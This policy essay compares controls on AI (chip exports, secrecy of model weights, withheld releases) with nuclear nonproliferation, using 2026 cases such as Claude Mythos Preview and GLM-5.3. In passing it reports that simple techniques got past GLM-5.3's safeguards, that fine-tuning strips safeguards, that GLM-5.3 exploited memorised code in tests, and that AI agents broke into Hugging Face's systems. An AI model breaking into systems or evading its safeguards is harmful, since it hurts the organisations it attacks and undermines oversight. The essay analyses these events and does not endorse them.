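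| Guarded weapons: a thief would get one bomb, and its owner could see that it was missing | A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place | Weaker while weights are private, absent once they are public |
| Tacit skill: engineers with drawings still needed years of practice | Training a leading model takes experience, but using a finished one takes little | Present for training, almost absent for use |
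| Low demand: most states did not want the bomb, or feared the penalties | Most governments and companies want AI | Absent for AI in general, present for some harmful uses |
| Detectability: many plants are visible, and tests leave traces | Large data centres are visible, but their purpose and the copying of weights are not | Weaker |
| What possession allows: a few bombs may deter attack, but using one risks retaliation | Owners use AI every day and gain from better models and more copies | Mostly absent |

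The commentary in AI Frontiers overstates how much chips differ from fissile material by describing nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. But states make enriched uranium and plutonium from natural uranium, and Ord notes that low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to control in the long run. The main barrier for both fissile material and chips is manufacturing, which is more concentrated for chips. Kemp counted fourteen countries that developed a usable centrifuge without foreign help, whereas a single Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch supplier.

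A more serious weakness of chip controls is that the amount of compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. A bomb requires a minimum amount of fissile material, but no comparable minimum is known for the compute an AI capability requires. Aschenbrenner estimates that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. If that continued, a capability that takes 10,000 chips now would take 1,000 in two years and 100 in four.

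If that trend continues, chip controls only postpone the spread of any fixed capability. They can still keep a rival behind the leaders, who apply the same methods to more chips. But a terrorist group needs only a model good enough for its attack, which is a problem for the argument Hendrycks and colleagues make. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests, but that correlation is across models and does not determine how much compute the same performance will require later.

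Algorithms also differ from bomb designs in how they combine with the physical input. In the earlier model of parallel jobs, stolen designs saved no time when making the fissile material took longer than designing the weapon. In AI, the two roughly multiply:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms

If export controls cut a rival's compute to a third, the rival can cancel the effect by stealing methods that are three times as efficient. No bomb design could have made up for a complete lack of uranium. Secrecy can therefore do more to control AI than it did to control nuclear weapons, provided laboratories can keep their secrets. It would do less if future progress came mainly from adding chips, because a thief with the best methods would still lack the hardware.

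The nuclear precedent fits AI worst on demand. In the earlier account of a government's choice, *B* was the value of the bomb and *P* was what the country would lose abroad by building it. For many states *P* was large. For ordinary AI *B* is high and *P* is close to zero, because no ally threatens to leave a government whose hospitals and offices use AI. Controls on AI in general would therefore have to hold back almost everyone, rather than the few determined governments that nuclear controls had to hold back. That includes companies, which built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero.

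Far fewer people want to use a model to engineer a pathogen, so the nuclear precedent fits a narrow ban on such capabilities better. But such a ban is difficult because the same model may help develop medicines. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with nuclear programmes, where they draw a sharp line between civil and military use. That line is less sharp than they suggest, because an enrichment plant can serve either purpose, but inspectors can at least measure how far a state has enriched its uranium.

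Detection would be harder too. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, and some senior American officials still refused to believe the evidence. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nothing similar is likely to reveal when a state first has an AI that surpasses people in every field. Hatz describes a more hopeful view from Baker, who studied how states verify nuclear arms agreements and thinks AI agreements might be verifiable to a similar standard if inspectors concentrate on chips. Nuclear detection was also far from perfect, since American intelligence missed Soviet centrifuge plants for decades.

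AI's value increases gradually with capability, which partly favours controls. A state that gets the bomb a year late still gets most of the protection it wanted, while a state that is always a year behind in AI may stay at a disadvantage. Incomplete controls could therefore be more useful against a rival state in AI than they were with nuclear weapons, although they remain weak against a group that needs only one dangerous capability.

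### A bomb design, a computer virus and a file of weights

Wellerstein estimates that nuclear secrets have little value because someone with a bomb design still has to build the bomb. He contrasts this with a computer virus, whose code is already the weapon.

Algorithms are like a bomb design in this respect, because someone who steals them still has to gather data and chips and train a model. Weights are much more like the virus, because the developer has already supplied the money, chips and skill needed to make them, and the result is a file. Aschenbrenner compares stealing that file to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison understates the problem because a bomb explodes once, while a thief can copy a file without limit, but it also overstates the problem because weights do nothing until someone runs them on suitable chips.

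How much protection this gives depends on how many chips the thief needs. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Running the model takes roughly 2 × *N* calculations per token. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, a thief with a thousandth of the training compute could process about 30 billion tokens, enough text for more than 200,000 books. Models that reason at length before they answer need more compute, and a large model needs several expensive chips just to hold its weights, but running a stolen model still takes far fewer chips than training it.

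A group that wants one expert assistant would therefore need little compute once it had a model's weights. A state that wanted to run millions of copies, for example to automate its own AI research, would need a great deal. Chip controls can still limit the state but would do little to stop the group. Stolen weights would thus reverse the nuclear pattern, in which the physical barrier was nearly complete for terrorists but only partial for governments.

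The old argument that a secret cannot be taken back once released is also stronger for model weights than for bomb designs. A government that obtained a leaked bomb design still needed years to build a bomb, and it might change its mind in that time. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without such a delay. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. The developer cannot recall or repair the copies, and Hendrycks and colleagues call such a release irreversible. The usual objection to secrecy, that officials end up hiding thousands of mostly harmless facts, is weaker here because a developer has only a few files to protect. Withholding them still has a drawback, since open weights let outside researchers and companies study and improve a model.

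The closest nuclear precedent for protecting AI model weights is the guarding of fissile material, which has a better record than the classification of weapon designs. But that protection relies partly on inspectors discovering that plutonium is missing. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer has to catch the thief in the act or notice the copy in use.

Whether a model's weights are as dangerous as a virus also depends on what a user asks the model to do. A model can write code for a cyberattack that works as soon as someone runs it, but for a physical weapon it can produce only instructions, and the user still needs materials, equipment and practice.

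## How well AI secrecy and chip controls have held so far

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withheld a model with unusual hacking skills from the public and gave it only to trusted defenders. Both measures were meant to gain time, so they should be judged by how long other developers took to reach the same capability and how the delay was used.

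### What the chip controls let through

American policy on chips loosened in late 2025, after three years of mostly tighter rules. That December, President Donald Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule then directed officials to judge each application on its merits instead of refusing by default. The conditions, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), included a cap on shipments to China at half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and testing of the chips by an independent laboratory in the United States. The H200 can train advanced models, but it is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump never approved sales of the generation in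 between.

The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out by restricting imports, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries reporting by Reuters, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

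China's shortage of chips in late 2026 was therefore partly its own choice, so American controls only partly explain it. The controls may have influenced that choice, since a government that has been cut off once has reason to want its own supply. Strict American nuclear controls led Swedish planners to the same conclusion in the 1950s.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they were unable to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the rule that reversed it, which BIS (2026) announced on 15 November 2026, more than four years after the first chip controls.

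Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule counts linked data centres together and can also cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40% of their top speed, a common rate in practice, 750 of these chips would need about a year to train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model of April 2026. The same chips could run a finished model for many users, so the limit restricts training much more than use.

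Renting may have mattered more than licensed sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, while licensed sales to China were less than $10 billion a year. But this is one bank's forecast, and part of the loss would come from a separate requirement for licences on most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Nvidia expected no loss of total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

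The rule singles out those five countries because buyers there might pass chips on to China, a risk known as "diversion". Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against one network over H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. If the middle estimate is right, smugglers brought in less than a quarter as many chips in 2024 as were later in Hong Kong. However, smuggled chips are probably more useful to buyers in China than smuggled centrifuge parts were to Libya, because China already has engineers who can build and run a data centre.

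### Smaller training runs, similar scores

If the controls worked, Chinese developers should have trained their models with less compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes training compute estimates and a capability score that combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Released | Calculations used in training | Confidence in that figure | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, American) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
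| GPT-5 (OpenAI, American) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 141 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, Chinese) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, Chinese, open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, Chinese, open-weight) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely | Not given |

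DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a seventh of the compute estimated for GPT-5 and a fiftieth of that for Grok 4, although it came out more than eight months after both. A chip shortage is one possible explanation. But OpenAI, which had no trouble buying chips, used even less compute for its open-weight model, perhaps because people who download a model want one that is cheap to run. The figures also cover only single models, not China's total compute.

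If the controls limited the size of Chinese training runs, they limited capability much less. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with roughly an eleventh of the estimated compute, and the margins of error for the two scores overlap.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between open-weight and closed models also shows how soon anyone can have a capability that a closed developer had first. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far back one had to go to find a leading closed model that was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher. Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that developers cannot see in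 advance and companies do not always release their best closed models.

A newer measurement gives a shorter lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on another general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon published Ergo's weights itself, so its capability spread without anyone having to evade a control.

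Open-weight models are further behind closed ones on hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched one released five months before. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months during most of 2025.

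AISI gives less weight to the network test because AISI has fewer networks than tasks and nobody defends the networks. But two other groups got similar results. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

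| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, averaged over five months | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability of the best open-weight model | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | A long attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
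| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking tasks, by how long they take an expert | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | An index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models lagged by the same 5.7 months, so at any given time they could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

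### Four months and four years

The four-month lag in AI can't be compared directly with the 49 months between the first American and Soviet bomb tests, because the two numbers measure different things. The AI lag is about a twelfth as long, but that alone doesn't show that AI controls are much weaker.

The Soviet figure is how long one determined government took to build the weapon, whereas the open-weight figure is how long it takes until anybody can download the capability. The closest nuclear equivalent to the open-weight figure would be the time until any group that wanted a bomb could have one, which has not happened in 81 years. A rival AI developer needs much less than four months to catch up. AISI found some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen in two closed models from competing companies, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both appeared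 in April 2026.

The nuclear and AI lags also start at different points. The United States held the Trinity test as soon as it had a bomb to test, whereas a company may use a model privately for months before releasing it, so measuring from release makes the AI lag look shorter than it is. A nuclear test also shows clearly whether a bomb works, while two models with the same benchmark score may differ in ways the benchmark misses.

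The Soviet Union spent most of its four years on mines, reactors and plants. AI developers who are a few months behind already have chips, staff and published research. The difference between four years and four months is therefore largely due to the technologies, and is little evidence of whether AI companies keep secrets better or worse than Los Alamos did.

### Stolen secrets and copied answers

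Developers could have closed the gap by stealing. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and software while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files would help someone build a system for training models, but they did not include the weights of a finished model.

Model weights may not be much safer. Newsit's Greek article *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. If the report is right and no state has yet stolen their best models, luck or a lack of effort by states is a more likely reason than strong defences. A theft could also have gone unnoticed.

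A competitor can also learn from a closed model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the accusation does not show how much the exchanges improved their models. But if distillation works well, it could help explain how Kimi K2.5 came so close to GPT-5 with so much less compute.

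Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has no good equivalent in the nuclear record, because nobody could learn to build a bomb by paying to use one. A company can block suspicious accounts, but it cannot hide answers from the customers who buy them. The only complete protection is to restrict who may use the model.

### Cheaper without any leak

Even if nobody stole or copied anything, a capability would still spread as it became cheaper. Suppose training a model costs *C* dollars today, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of *r* each year. The cost reaches a lower amount *c* after ln(*C*/*c*) / ln(*r*) years. The formula gives the following times for a training run that costs $1 billion today.

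| Yearly fall in cost | Years until $100 million | Years until $10 million | Years until $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

A few companies and governments can afford to spend a billion dollars, while many thousands of organisations could afford a million. At either rate, the cost of the capability would fall from a billion dollars to a million in less time than Pakistan needed to build a bomb.

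Aschenbrenner assumes that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls roughly threefold a year, and Epoch AI's data suggest that this rate is not too high. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, used less than a sixth as many and scored seven points higher. This implies a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, and the true rate would be higher because DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4.

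Other pairs of models imply that the compute needed falls far faster. In May 2025 a new version of DeepSeek-R1 matched the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about an eighth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall several thousandfold in a year, which nobody has observed. A follower can save compute because it knows what is possible and which methods have worked, and it may also use distillation. Comparisons between a leader and a follower mix these savings with the general improvement in methods, so they make a sixfold fall plausible but cannot confirm it.

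The calculation covers only compute. Failed experiments, salaries and data add to the cost, so a newcomer with exactly $1 million would still fall short. But chips also become cheaper, which would shorten the times in the table.

Using a model is already cheap. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. Export controls on data centre chips cannot prevent people from running models on consumer cards.

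### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest trial of secrecy in AI so far is Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic described it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish on its own. Epoch AI compared it with other models on about fifteen cyber tests and agreed that it was a major advance in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

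In August Zhipu AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, concludes that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On one test, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could easily be chance. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude.

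Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it sells closed models and argues that open release of such capabilities is dangerous. Broader tests show a larger gap. Barry's estimate of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen realistic attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had started on the same progression in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In another test, the model had to find flaws planted in public code, and its memory of the original code helped in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Its scores may therefore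 overstate what it could do with unfamiliar software, although Irregular has seen closed models use memory in the same way.

The restriction therefore kept capabilities like those of Mythos Preview from the general public for at least four months, and longer if the broader tests are a better measure. It probably did little to delay GLM-5.3, except by denying Zhipu AI a chance to distil Mythos Preview. Its main effect was to limit who could use such capabilities in the meantime.

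### What defenders can do with a few months

Supporters of restricted release can answer that a few months are enough, provided defenders use them to repair software before attackers get the same tools. AISI makes this point when it describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Unlike the delay argument for nuclear secrecy, this argument does not depend on anyone giving up.

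The 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing are the best evidence for the argument. A repaired flaw stays repaired, even after attackers catch up. But once a flaw is found, someone still has to write the repair, and users have to install it.

Attackers can use the repairs as well. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, they publish the changed code before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such changes to work out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of compute each time. Soviet readers similarly learned from the differences between the two printings of the Smyth Report. A software maker could reduce this risk by keeping each repair secret until users receive it, which requires secrecy for days or weeks instead of years.

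In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert discusses "Black October", a wave of announcements in October 2026 of critical flaws in widely used software. He cites a report that the people who respond to such emergencies were overstretched, but he takes this as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. His reading is plausible, but the announcements would look much the same whether defenders or attackers were finding the flaws first.

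Open-weight models can help defenders too. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such models could stop millions of other attacks. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a gang of extortionists can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. If that is right, organisations such as hospitals, which most need the extra months, are the least able to use them.

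Some governments are already planning for the lead to end. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think these capabilities can be limited to well-meaning users.

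In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. In the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule, both plan to move their own systems to newer forms of cryptography that do not have these weaknesses. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

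Two competing companies made similar discoveries within months of each other, so a third may soon do the same. If an open-weight model could repeat the work three to seven months after the announcement, that would happen between March and July 2027, about when the two companies expect to finish replacing their own cryptography. Those dates are probably too early, because the measured lags start when a closed model is released, and these models have not been released. But most organisations will need longer than the two companies to replace their cryptography. Every other laboratory also learned from the announcement that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, much as Hiroshima showed that a bomb was feasible. The companies could hardly have urged everyone else to hurry without revealing this.
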